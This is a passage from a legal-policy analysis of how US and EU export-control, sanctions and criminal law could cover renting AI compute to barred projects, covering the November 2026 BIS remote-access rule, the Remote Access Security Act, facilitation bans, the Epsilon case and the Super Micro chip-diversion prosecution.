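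An executive who orders staff to avoid the lawyers probably can't escape criminal liability that way. Courts developed willful blindness mainly for defendants who avoided learning facts, but in *United States v. Stadtmauer* (2010), a tax case, the Third Circuit allowed jurors to apply it to a defendant who avoided learning the law. The executive's order would be evidence that he expected unfavorable advice. A supplier that tells its lawyer everything and honestly follows the advice generally isn't acting willfully, even if the lawyer turns out to be wrong, so the willfulness requirement gives honest companies a reason to seek advice.

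Requiring proof that a supplier knew the rules favors the ignorant over the well informed. A large cloud company has compliance training, screening software and a legal department, which all help to show that it knew the rules, while a three-person reseller has none of these. One remedy is to make every supplier above a certain size sign a yearly statement that it has read the rules on barred projects, so that it would find it hard to plead ignorance later.

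How much willfulness matters also depends on the offense. Under the list draft, a supplier that knows its customer is on a published list of barred projects almost certainly knows that serving it is illegal, so adding "willfully" would change little. Under the activity draft, an engineer might know that a training run will exceed 10^25 operations but not that it needs a permit. Adding "willfully" to that draft would protect someone who made an honest mistake about a new and technical rule, so Congress should probably include it, at least until the rule is well known.

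### Europe's middle level

The European Union's Directive 2024/1226, which requires member states to make sanctions violations a crime, adds a level of fault between honest mistake and intent. Most of its offenses require intent, but trading in military goods or listed dual-use goods (which have both civilian and military uses) must also be a crime when someone does it with "serious negligence". The same applies to brokering, technical assistance and other services relating to those goods.

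This division would treat sellers and renters of compute differently. The dual-use list includes high-performance computers, so a dealer who sold a server of eight H100s to a sanctioned buyer through gross carelessness would probably commit a crime. A cloud company that rented out the same server just as carelessly would have a good defense, because the directive requires intent for services in general. Prosecutors might answer that renting out a server is a service relating to a listed item, but that wording seems aimed at services such as repairs and brokering.

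The distinction already matters for compute suppliers because, since November 25, 2025, the EU has restricted the supply of high-performance computing to the Russian government and Russian entities, including access to computing accelerated by graphics processors, according to Mondaq's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia*. The restriction also covers access to platforms for training AI models. Together with the directive, the restriction comes close to a compute-supply offense, though it depends on the customer's nationality rather than on any particular AI project.

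European "intent" can also be easier to prove than it sounds. *Implementing EU Sanctions Through Criminal Law* (2026), an article on Slovakia's new law, explains that intent under Slovak law includes foreseeing that a prohibited result is possible and accepting it. The compliance officer who believes the shell is probably the laboratory, and approves the rental anyway, might well meet that test. She would not have acted willfully under IEEPA unless she also knew the rental was unlawful.

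The directive's fines could be far larger than IEEPA's. For most offenses, each country must set its maximum company fine at or above either 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million, whichever it chooses. For a cloud company with €100 billion in turnover, the 5% option would allow a fine of €5 billion. The maximum prison sentence for individuals must be at least five years for most violations worth €100,000 or more, and for trade offenses involving military or listed dual-use goods of any value. Countries may exempt violations worth less than €10,000, which would cover the start-up's single chip, but they must add up linked violations by the same offender.

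Slovakia had to create a new category of fault, serious negligence, to comply. Since August 2025, its criminal code has defined this as breaching the usual standard of caution, or a legal duty, in a "particularly indifferent" or seriously careless way. The article gives ignoring obvious warning signs and failing to set up mandatory compliance systems as likely examples. It also predicts that courts will have trouble separating serious negligence from ordinary negligence and from indirect intent, and deciding which employee was to blame for a company's failings. It warns that prosecutors could use the new category when they can't prove intent.

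The unopened alert on day 3 is a good test case for compute. Missing one alert looks like ordinary negligence. A company that left every alert unopened for a year would probably be seriously negligent, but under American law it might still have committed no crime. A middle level of fault would cover that company, but civil penalties also work well when a company failed to look, and they don't require a jury to decide how careless it was.

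Member states have been slow to apply the directive. The deadline was May 20, 2025, and two months later the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 of the 26 countries it binds (Denmark has an opt-out). Nine of those cases remained open by June 18, 2026, according to O'Kane's *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (2026), although Italy, Czechia, Hungary and Malta had passed laws in the meantime. The Commission gave Spain, France and Austria two months to finish or risk being taken to court (*June infringements package*, 2026). Spain's bill was stuck in a parliamentary committee (Lupicinio International Law Firm, *Brussels issues an ultimatum to Spain*), and Austria's government was deadlocked over penalties (Vindobona, *EU Commission Steps Up Legal Pressure on Vienna*). It is too early to tell whether the middle level changes how companies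 behave. The delays suggest that a treaty on barred AI projects should allow countries more than a year to write its crimes into national law.

### Could IEEPA reach an American project?

To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over a mainly foreign threat, and the measures must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The emergency requirement is not much of an obstacle in practice. Hajavi's conviction was still based on an emergency that President Clinton declared over Iran in 1995.

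In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited what the president can do once those conditions are met, holding six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the statute to impose tariffs on most imports. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice Roberts found no sign that Congress meant that word to include a power to tax. Three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress must clearly authorize a presidential power of such economic and political importance, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

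The Supreme Court's tariff decision doesn't undermine a ban on supplying compute to a foreign laboratory. IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prohibit" transactions, and the dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, observed that nobody disputed the power to impose total embargoes. A levy on every chip-hour sold to foreign customers would be legally vulnerable, because it looks like raising revenue. IEEPA's exemption for information might protect some exchanges of software or models, though probably not the rental of chips.

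Sanctions are much harder to apply to an American project, such as a California laboratory with American owners and rented chips in Virginia. The president might argue that the threat comes partly from abroad because foreign spies could steal the model, and courts are reluctant to second-guess a declared emergency. But the rental would still involve no foreign property interest.

Real companies are seldom purely domestic. A laboratory may have a Japanese investor or a loan from a bank in Abu Dhabi. IEEPA covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest", so the government could argue that a 5% foreign shareholding is enough for the statute to apply. The Treasury has used IEEPA inside the country before, when it froze the assets of the Oregon charity in *Al Haramain*.

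That argument would probably fail if the foreign stake was incidental. The Supreme Court described IEEPA's powers as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and shutting off a California company's servers because of a minority investor doesn't fit either description well. The three justices who wanted clear authorization would also ask why no president had used the law this way before. Even if the government won, the laboratory could buy out the investor and rent again. ECRA doesn't require an emergency, but it mainly governs exports and similar transfers, so it wouldn't cover domestic projects. Congress would have to pass a new statute for those, and it could copy section 1705's two levels of punishment without requiring an emergency or a foreign interest.

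## How far does US law already forbid renting compute to foreign companies?

Until late 2026, a foreign company that could not lawfully buy advanced American chips could usually rent them instead. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of that gap, but only when chips in data centers outside the United States are rented to customers from China or other arms-embargoed countries. It restricts these rentals indirectly, by requiring suppliers to get a license before they send chips abroad, or change how chips there are used, in order to rent them to such a customer. The rule would cover the hypothetical rental only if the servers were abroad and the laboratory or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those countries.

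### Why renting did not count as exporting

A customer who rents a chip sends data to it and gets results back, but the chip doesn't move. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software similarly, so a company in Ohio could let someone in Beijing run a program on its server as long as the user could not download the program or obtain its code, a license key or controlled technology.

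Cloud companies have based their compliance on this understanding for nearly twenty years (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). That understanding became harder to defend in November 2023, when BIS began to require a license for selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Mondaq 2026). A Malaysian firm with no Chinese owner could still buy those chips and rent them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, or directly to the parent company in Shanghai.

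### The limits that already applied

Sanctions law has always covered renting compute. OFAC's rules forbid Americans to provide services to companies whose assets the Treasury has blocked, so an American cloud company could not rent them a server in any country. The Entity List was weaker, because a company on it needed a license to receive the chips but could generally rent time on them without one.

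Under section 744.6 of the EAR, export law also requires Americans to get a license before performing a service that they know may help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or may help certain foreign military-intelligence agencies. This applies even if nothing crosses a border. BIS's 2025 policy on AI training relied on controls of this kind, though BIS had not broadly regulated remote access before, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

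Section 744.6 is the part of export law most like a compute-supply offense, because it forbids the service itself. Its weakness is that it applies only if the provider knows the customer has a prohibited purpose. If a Shanghai laboratory rented 1,000 chips to train a commercial chatbot, the cloud company would have no reason to think the work would support missile development.

BIS could also attach conditions to licenses. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the buyer to screen remote users and the applicant to list in advance any remote users located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A supplier that doesn't need a license doesn't have to provide this list.

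### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. Under it, a supplier needs a license when all of the following are true:

- It exports advanced chips, or servers containing them, from the United States, sends them from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or transfers them within a foreign country.
- The chips are for use in a data center.
- The data center will provide, directly or indirectly, more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of the combined speed of a group of chips.
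- That compute will go to, or be used for, a company that has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability.

The arms-embargoed countries are those in Country Group D:5 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran as well as Haiti and Zimbabwe. The rule also covers related software and technology, and it still applies if a foreign manufacturer builds American chips into its own machine. BIS will consider license applications case by case, so a supplier has some chance of approval.

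Violations carry ECRA's penalties, but the license requirement applies only if a company knows or suspects that the chips it sends abroad will serve a Chinese customer. Without that knowledge or suspicion, the company does not face even a civil penalty under this rule.

The words "directly or indirectly" and "to or for" cover much of the concealment in the hypothetical rental. If the cloud company knows about the laboratory, it makes no difference that the laboratory rents the chips through a reseller or a nominally independent shell company.

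### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed and halves the length, so the TPP is the same. Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to about 15,800 each.

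The aggregate figure is a simple sum. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, tell license applicants to add together the TPP of every chip in an item. The threshold therefore works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, which would cost about $36,500 a day to rent at $2 per chip-hour. The 1,000 chips in the hypothetical rental have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, almost a third over the limit. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

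TPP measures speed, but the total computation in a training run is speed multiplied by time. The laboratory could stay below the threshold by renting 750 chips for 120 days instead of 1,000 for 90, and it would get the same 2.16 million chip-hours at the same price. If it kept the 750 chips for about 13 months, it could complete a 10^25-operation run. A compute law aimed at training should therefore also count total operations, and use a speed limit mainly to identify customers to review early.

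Splitting the chips between buildings is another way to stay under the limit, and the rule partly prevents it. BIS adds up compute across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls of 500 chips that one operator runs as a single system would together exceed the threshold. Two competing companies that each rent 500 chips to the same laboratory would probably not count as linked, and they might not know about each other. The laboratory would have to coordinate its training over a slower connection, which would make training harder but not always impractical.

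Operators also have to decide which customers' compute to add together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to compute for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others, so an operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 400 H100s, would be unwise to assume that they count separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping compute for companies from embargoed countries separate from their other compute. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up compute as matters for public comment.

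### Does a company that only rents out capacity need a license?

US law often forbids renting compute to foreign companies without a license, because BIS treats a change in how chips are used as a transfer, even if nobody moves them. If an overseas data center starts providing Chinese companies with more compute than the threshold after receiving its chips, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. A cloud company that bought 1,000 H100s for a Malaysian data center to serve local banks would therefore need a license before renting them all to a Shanghai laboratory.

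The same reasoning excludes chips in the United States. Under ECRA, an in-country transfer is a change of use or user within a foreign country, so a company in Virginia that rents out chips it bought there has neither exported them nor made an in-country transfer. Wiley's reading supports this, since the firm thinks the rule only narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing.

The invented rental comes out differently depending on where the servers and the laboratory are:

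| Location of the servers | Headquarters of the laboratory's ultimate parent | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | China | Yes, if the supplier has the required knowledge |
| Malaysia | France | No |
| Virginia | China | Apparently not |
| Virginia | California | No |

It seems strange that Virginia is the safer place from which to serve a Chinese laboratory. Chips at home are less worrying in that American police can seize them and American courts can order a company to switch them off. But neither happens unless the government learns about the rental, and the rule doesn't require the Virginia company to report it.

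Tying the offense to a transfer also causes trouble when the supplier learns who its client is only after the rental has begun. Suppose the cloud company in Malaysia starts the rental in good faith and discovers on day 40 that its client is a front for the Shanghai laboratory. The chips' use changed on day 1, when the company didn't know this, and hasn't changed since, so its lawyer could argue that leaving them running on day 41 is not a new transfer. BIS might answer that the company is still putting the chips to a forbidden use, and renewing the contract or adding a server would be a large risk. A statute that made *providing compute* the crime would plainly cover continuing the rental on day 41.

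The reseller is further from the hardware. It has a contract and passwords, but may never possess a chip or decide which machines the client uses. A prosecutor could argue that the reseller caused or assisted the data center's violation, but that argument is harder to make if the data center's owner didn't know about the laboratory and so needed no license.

### Shopping recommendations and the five countries

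The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent thousands of chips in Thailand to recommend products. BIS exempted these systems on the grounds that they don't pose the same national-security threat as advanced AI models.

That may be true of the systems themselves, but a company that rents chips to recommend shoes can then use its own chips to train a language model. The exemption also depends on what the customer runs, which a provider of encrypted or bare-metal machines can't easily check. Congress could allow a similar exception in a compute law, but it should require the customer to state the purpose in writing and let the provider end the rental if its meters suggest a different use.

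Separately from the remote-access control, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly.

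This requirement applies regardless of the chips' purpose or number. A Malaysian company needs a licensed supplier even if it intends to serve only a French laboratory, while Amazon could receive the same chips next door with only a report required. The difference makes some sense if BIS can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage that would be hard to justify to Malaysia in a treaty on barred AI projects.

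### The dispute over existing data centers

Data centers that already provided more compute than the threshold to companies from embargoed countries have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS says that any that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean that they could have trouble buying more chips. This is an odd sanction for violating what BIS presents as a license requirement. BIS may have seen that its case for treating an existing service as a new transfer was weak, and chosen a threat that it could carry out without winning that argument.

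The threat is serious for a data center operator waiting on its next order of chips, but much less so for one that has all the chips it needs and plans to run them until they wear out.

Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that companies from China and similar countries used remotely. If the original exports were lawful, the rule affects only what suppliers do from now on, but if they were unlawful, an older provision called General Prohibition Ten could also apply. It forbids using, selling or servicing an item with knowledge that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it.

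In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 restriction on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had remained in force. Some exporters may have thought otherwise, because a year earlier BIS had announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq, BIS told genuine data-center operators that they could, until further notice, keep using the chips they had if they otherwise complied with the EAR. Arise News' *US Moves to Block Chinese Firms From Accessing Advanced Nvidia Chips* cites a semiconductor industry source who thought exporters might have sent hundreds of thousands of chips through this loophole.

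BIS calls the November rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. That is reasonable as policy, since a ban on buying achieves little if renting is easy, but the opinions of 2009 and 2014 make it less convincing as a description of the law before November. A supplier on trial for a rental that predates the rule could show the jury those opinions as evidence that it did not act willfully. It could also cite *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), in which the Supreme Court held that a company accused of polluting a river should have been allowed to present proof that the responsible agency's regulations had misled it about the law.

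How the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government relied on ECRA to issue all 132 pages without first asking for public comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies months to sign long rentals, but without it, operators have to comply with a new method of adding up compute before anyone outside government has tested it.

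### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate compute rental. ECRA now gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and over certain activities by Americans that are connected with weapons or foreign military intelligence. The bill would add "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

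Under that definition, it wouldn't matter whether the chips were in Malaysia or Virginia. If BIS issued a rule under the new power, the Virginia company could need a license to serve the Shanghai laboratory, and it would be much easier to treat keeping the service running on day 41 as a violation. A shell company registered in Delaware would not be a foreign person, but the engineers in Shanghai who logged in through its account would be.

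The bill would not by itself forbid any rental. Baker McKenzie thinks that BIS may not restrict many cloud services because of the determination the bill requires. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said in the House debate that if a Chinese firm wanted to rent advanced chips in an overseas data center, Commerce could require a license if it found a risk to national security (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026).

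The bill's treatment of fault is confusing. It defines remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", and the grammar attaches those words to the foreign user, who is unlikely to log in to 1,000 chips through negligence. The sponsors presumably had the provider in mind, since a provider can carelessly let the wrong customer in. The definition also states that it does not lower the mental state needed for a crime under ECRA, so prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness. A compute statute should state directly what the provider must know.

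The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and Wise lists two Republicans and two Democrats backing the Senate version. The Senate sent the House bill to its Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. In June, Lawler, the bill's House sponsor, tried to attach it to the annual defense bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Lawler's bill does not appear to have become law by December 5, 2026, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then.

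The November rule makes the bill less urgent for overseas data centers. But the rule's opponents can ask why the House voted for the bill, which would give BIS power over remote access, if BIS already had that power. BIS's best answer is that its rule regulates only transfers of hardware, which ECRA already covers. That answer is strong for a sale of chips to a Malaysian data center but weaker for a long-standing rental in which nothing has changed. Enacting the bill would remove most of the doubt about future rentals.

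Baumgartner's examples of dangerous remote access included training AI systems "that evade human oversight", which is close to the kind of project a government might bar for safety reasons. But the new power would cover only foreign users. If a California laboratory rented the same chips to train the same system, BIS would have no more authority to stop the rental than it has now.

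## How can brokers, resellers and financiers be held liable?

Export controls mostly concern whoever ships or operates the chips, and brokers and lenders may do neither. The Iran sanctions cover such people by forbidding Americans to facilitate a deal that they could not lawfully make themselves. A compute law could copy that ban and extend it to domestic projects. It should punish only people who know what they are helping, because otherwise it would also cover a laboratory's landlord and power company.

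### The ban on facilitation

Under section 560.208 of eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, a US person may not "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" a foreign person's deal if a US person could not lawfully make the same deal. The US person can be liable even if the foreign person did nothing illegal, whereas ordinary aiding and abetting requires that someone committed the underlying crime. If Singapore's law lets a reseller there rent chips to a barred laboratory, an American bank that guaranteed the payment would still break a rule written this way.

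The rules do not fully define facilitation, but section 560.417 gives examples, including referring business. According to FindLaw's *Facilitation; change of policies and procedures; referral of business opportunities offshore*, this includes referring purchase orders and requests for bids involving Iran that the American company could not answer itself. A salesperson would break a similar rule for compute by turning the laboratory down and forwarding its request for 1,000 chips to a friend at a foreign reseller, even if the friend paid no commission.

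The other examples concern company procedures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facilitation; change of policies and procedures; referral of business opportunities offshore* (2013) bars an American parent from changing its own procedures, or a foreign affiliate's, so that the affiliate can take on a particular Iranian contract without the approval it used to need. Suppose a cloud company's headquarters must approve any rental of more than 500 chips, and it drops that requirement for its Malaysian subsidiary in the week the laboratory asks for 1,000. TURBOFAC, a research service on sanctions, reads the text as covering such a change even if no deal follows. The regulation's example would not cover a company whose subsidiary never needed approval, because that company has not changed its procedures.

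Not every sanctions program has a facilitation ban. TURBOFAC found explicit bans in all the IEEPA embargoes in force in April 2024, though those for North Korea and Syria seemed narrower. The facilitation ban in the Ukraine- and Russia-related rules applies to only three of their prohibitions, according to CustomsMobile's *Prohibited facilitation*.

Programs based on lists need the ban less, because they usually forbid services "to, or for the benefit of" a listed party. A bank that finances a listed laboratory's rental of compute is probably providing such a service. A broker who deals only with the cloud company could dispute that its service benefits the laboratory, so a compute law based on a list should still mention brokers and lenders.

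### Evasion, causing a violation and indirect sales

Section 560.203 forbids transactions that evade the Iran rules or cause someone else to violate them. The word "cause" matters when the supplier is innocent. Suppose a reseller lies about its client, and a cloud company unknowingly supplies a barred laboratory. If the ban on supply has no fault requirement, the cloud company has violated it and the reseller has caused the violation. If the ban requires knowledge, the cloud company hasn't violated it, so the reseller hasn't caused a violation.

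Federal criminal law already has a way around this. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who willfully causes someone else to do an act is guilty if the act would have been a crime had he done it himself. A compute statute could apply the same principle to civil penalties. (OFAC also uses the causing rule against foreign companies that draw Americans into forbidden deals.)

Section 560.204 applies a "reason to know" rule to sales through another country when the buyer specifically intends the goods or services for Iran. The rule also covers goods or services meant for incorporation into a product that will go exclusively or predominantly to Iran. Under a similar rule for compute, it would be no defense that the reseller had added its own training software before reselling the chip time.

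Section 560.206 covers American middlemen because it lists brokering and financing among the dealings it forbids. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) was more specific and barred Americans from arranging a loan or guarantee "specifically to enable" someone to supply Iran.

### Epsilon and its distributor in Dubai

The leading case on selling through a distributor is the D.C. Circuit's *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017). Between 2008 and 2012, Epsilon, the California car-stereo company, sent Asra in Dubai 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million. OFAC began investigating Epsilon in 2011 over a separate package sent directly from its headquarters to an address in Tehran. Epsilon's president denied knowing about the package and suggested that a junior employee had sent it. OFAC closed that matter with a warning letter in January 2012.

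By then OFAC had also found payments to Epsilon from a Dubai bank on Asra's behalf, and had looked at Asra's website. Asra said there that it had been in the Iranian market for ten years and had 150 sales agents in the country, and every dealer it listed was in Iran. Epsilon had copied some of the site's photographs into a gallery labeled "Iran" on its own website.

Epsilon sent the last five of its 39 shipments after the warning letter. OFAC classed those five as "egregious" and fined the company $4,073,000 for all 39, about 20% more than the goods were worth.

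Epsilon argued that OFAC had to prove the stereos reached Iran. Judge Thomas Griffith disagreed, reasoning that someone who mails his brother a birthday card has sent it even if it has not arrived. The violation was complete when Epsilon shipped the goods with reason to know that Asra meant to send them to Iran. A government applying this rule to compute would not have to prove that the laboratory ever logged in.

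Epsilon also claimed an "inventory exception" for goods that go into a distributor's general stock, but the court found no such exception. Epsilon's reason to know was easy to show for the first 34 shipments, since nothing suggested that Asra sold anywhere but Iran. OFAC's 2002 guidance goes further and covers distributors that deal "predominately" with Iran. The court expressly left open whether knowing that a distributor deals predominately with Iran would be enough by itself.

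The last five shipments were harder to judge. An Asra manager had been emailing Epsilon about a shop he was opening in Dubai. He worried that the products might not stand the heat and complained about a local competitor, and one of Epsilon's owners told him the Dubai market was "all yours". The emails all came after OFAC's first subpoena, so they might have been a cover story. Or Epsilon might have taken the warning seriously and kept selling only because it believed the shop was real. The court did not choose between these explanations, but it faulted OFAC for not explaining its own choice.

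Hughes Hubbard explains that the court sent the whole penalty back to OFAC because the emails were also relevant to whether the last five shipments were egregious. Judge Laurence Silberman would have sent back all 39 findings of liability as well. OFAC and Epsilon settled in 2018 for $1.5 million.

A reseller with one client resembles Asra before 2012, because everything it buys goes to the same place. But Asra advertised its market, while the reseller in the hypothetical rental hides its client. *Epsilon* would help prove that the cloud company knew the chips were going to the shell, but not that it had reason to connect the shell with the laboratory. Investigators could also face emails like those in *Epsilon*. If the reseller had spent two months writing to the cloud company about hospitals in Kuala Lumpur, the cloud company would have a decent defense, whether or not the hospitals existed.

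### Aiding a violation under export law

The EAR's equivalents are in 15 CFR 764.2, which forbids anyone to cause, aid, abet, induce, permit or approve a violation, or to act with intent to evade the rules. Like General Prohibition Ten, it also bans dealing in items known to be involved in a violation, including one that is about to occur. This ban covers financing, as BIS reminded banks in October 2024, and negotiating such a deal, so it applies to a broker who never owns the goods.

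These bans apply only if someone violates the EAR, so they are narrower than the Iran facilitation ban. If an American arranges for a Shanghai laboratory to rent chips in Virginia, the rental apparently needs no license, so the American has not aided a violation. The bans also apply only to a controlled *item*, while a loan to a cloud customer may finance electricity and salaries as well as chip time.

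BIS maintains that it can fine someone for aiding a violation without proving knowledge. FedEx challenged that position after paying BIS $500,000 in 2018 over deliveries to parties on the Entity List. It argued that aiding and abetting has always required knowledge, and that a carrier cannot investigate millions of parcels a day. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, but it considered only whether BIS had plainly exceeded its powers.

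The result is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's approach in *Taamneh*, where serving the public without discrimination counted in a company's favor. The difference may be tolerable when the penalty is a modest fine on a large carrier. But the same rule would be a poor one for a compute law, because almost anyone who does business with a cloud company could turn out to have aided a violation.

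### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The largest current prosecution over AI chips involves a seller, a broker and an alleged financier. No jury has heard it yet, so most of what follows is allegation.

The first indictment came in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, two insiders at an American server maker worked with an outside broker to get servers to China without a license. The department did not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) confirmed that the defendants were affiliated with it.

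Prosecutors allege that the insiders told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as though they were for its own use. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

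Super Micro's compliance team and the Commerce Department both wanted to see the servers that Company-1 had supposedly kept. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Before the Commerce inspection, security cameras recorded the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

The second indictment, which the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced on December 8, names the financier, a Chinese businessman called Shuwei Shao. He allegedly used his companies as a front for orders that were really for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the department as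 saying that Shao "financed the procurement" and coordinated the onward shipment. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors told reporters that one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

| Person or company | Alleged role | Position on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Seller: Super Micro co-founder and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
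| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Seller: Super Micro manager in Taiwan | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October |
| Shuwei Shao | Financier and shipping coordinator | Fugitive |
| Super Micro | Manufacturer of the servers | Not charged |
| Megaspeed | Customer | Not charged, under investigation |

Prosecutors charged each man with conspiring to violate ECRA (up to 20 years in prison), to smuggle goods from the United States (up to 5) and to defraud the United States (up to 5). Sun's plea also covered a fourth count, conspiring to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

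Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). In March, the company put both employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, according to *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). The company can still be liable even if the employees broke its policy, because the alleged sales were part of their jobs and brought in revenue. But the indictment describes a compliance team fooled by dummy servers, which makes a charge against the company less likely.

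Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) describes what followed. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

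The charges do not accuse Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". That fairly describes the problem with indirect sales, though Nvidia did cut off one such customer after investigators asked about it.

Prosecutors used conspiracy law against Shao, not a rule about finance. Conspiracy law works well if they have messages showing an agreement, and it doesn't require a completed sale. In a separate case over orders through Thailand, the Justice Department charged three people although two of their alleged orders fell through, one after the seller failed to verify who would use the chips. Conspiracy law works badly against a financier who knows what the money is for but avoids discussing it. A ban on knowingly financing a violation would cover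 him.

### The reseller in the invented rental

The reseller that set up the shell company and knew about the laboratory would clearly be liable under the list draft, because it sells chip time and so provides compute itself. Under rules like those for Iran, it would also have evaded the ban by creating the shell, and caused the cloud company's violation by lying to that company.

Under the laws that prosecutors used against Liaw and the others, the same reseller might escape conviction. The smuggling charge wouldn't apply if the chips stayed where they were. The ECRA charge would apply only if the rental needed an export license, as some do under the November 2026 rule. Conspiracy to defraud the United States means obstructing the government by deceit, which covers showing dummy servers to a Commerce inspector but generally not lying only to a private cloud company. A law that required cloud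 companies to send customer records to the government would change that, because those records would include the reseller's lie.

Inspections of rented chips would also work differently. An inspector who visited the cloud company would find all 1,000 chips in their racks with the right serial numbers. Someone cheating through a rental would fake the customer's identity, so inspectors would have to check account records, payments and logins.

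Suppose the reseller never asked who was behind its five-week-old client. It probably had reason to know that something was wrong, which could justify a civil penalty. Whether it had reason to suspect *this laboratory* depends on the same clues as for the cloud company, though the reseller probably saw more of them because it dealt with the client directly.

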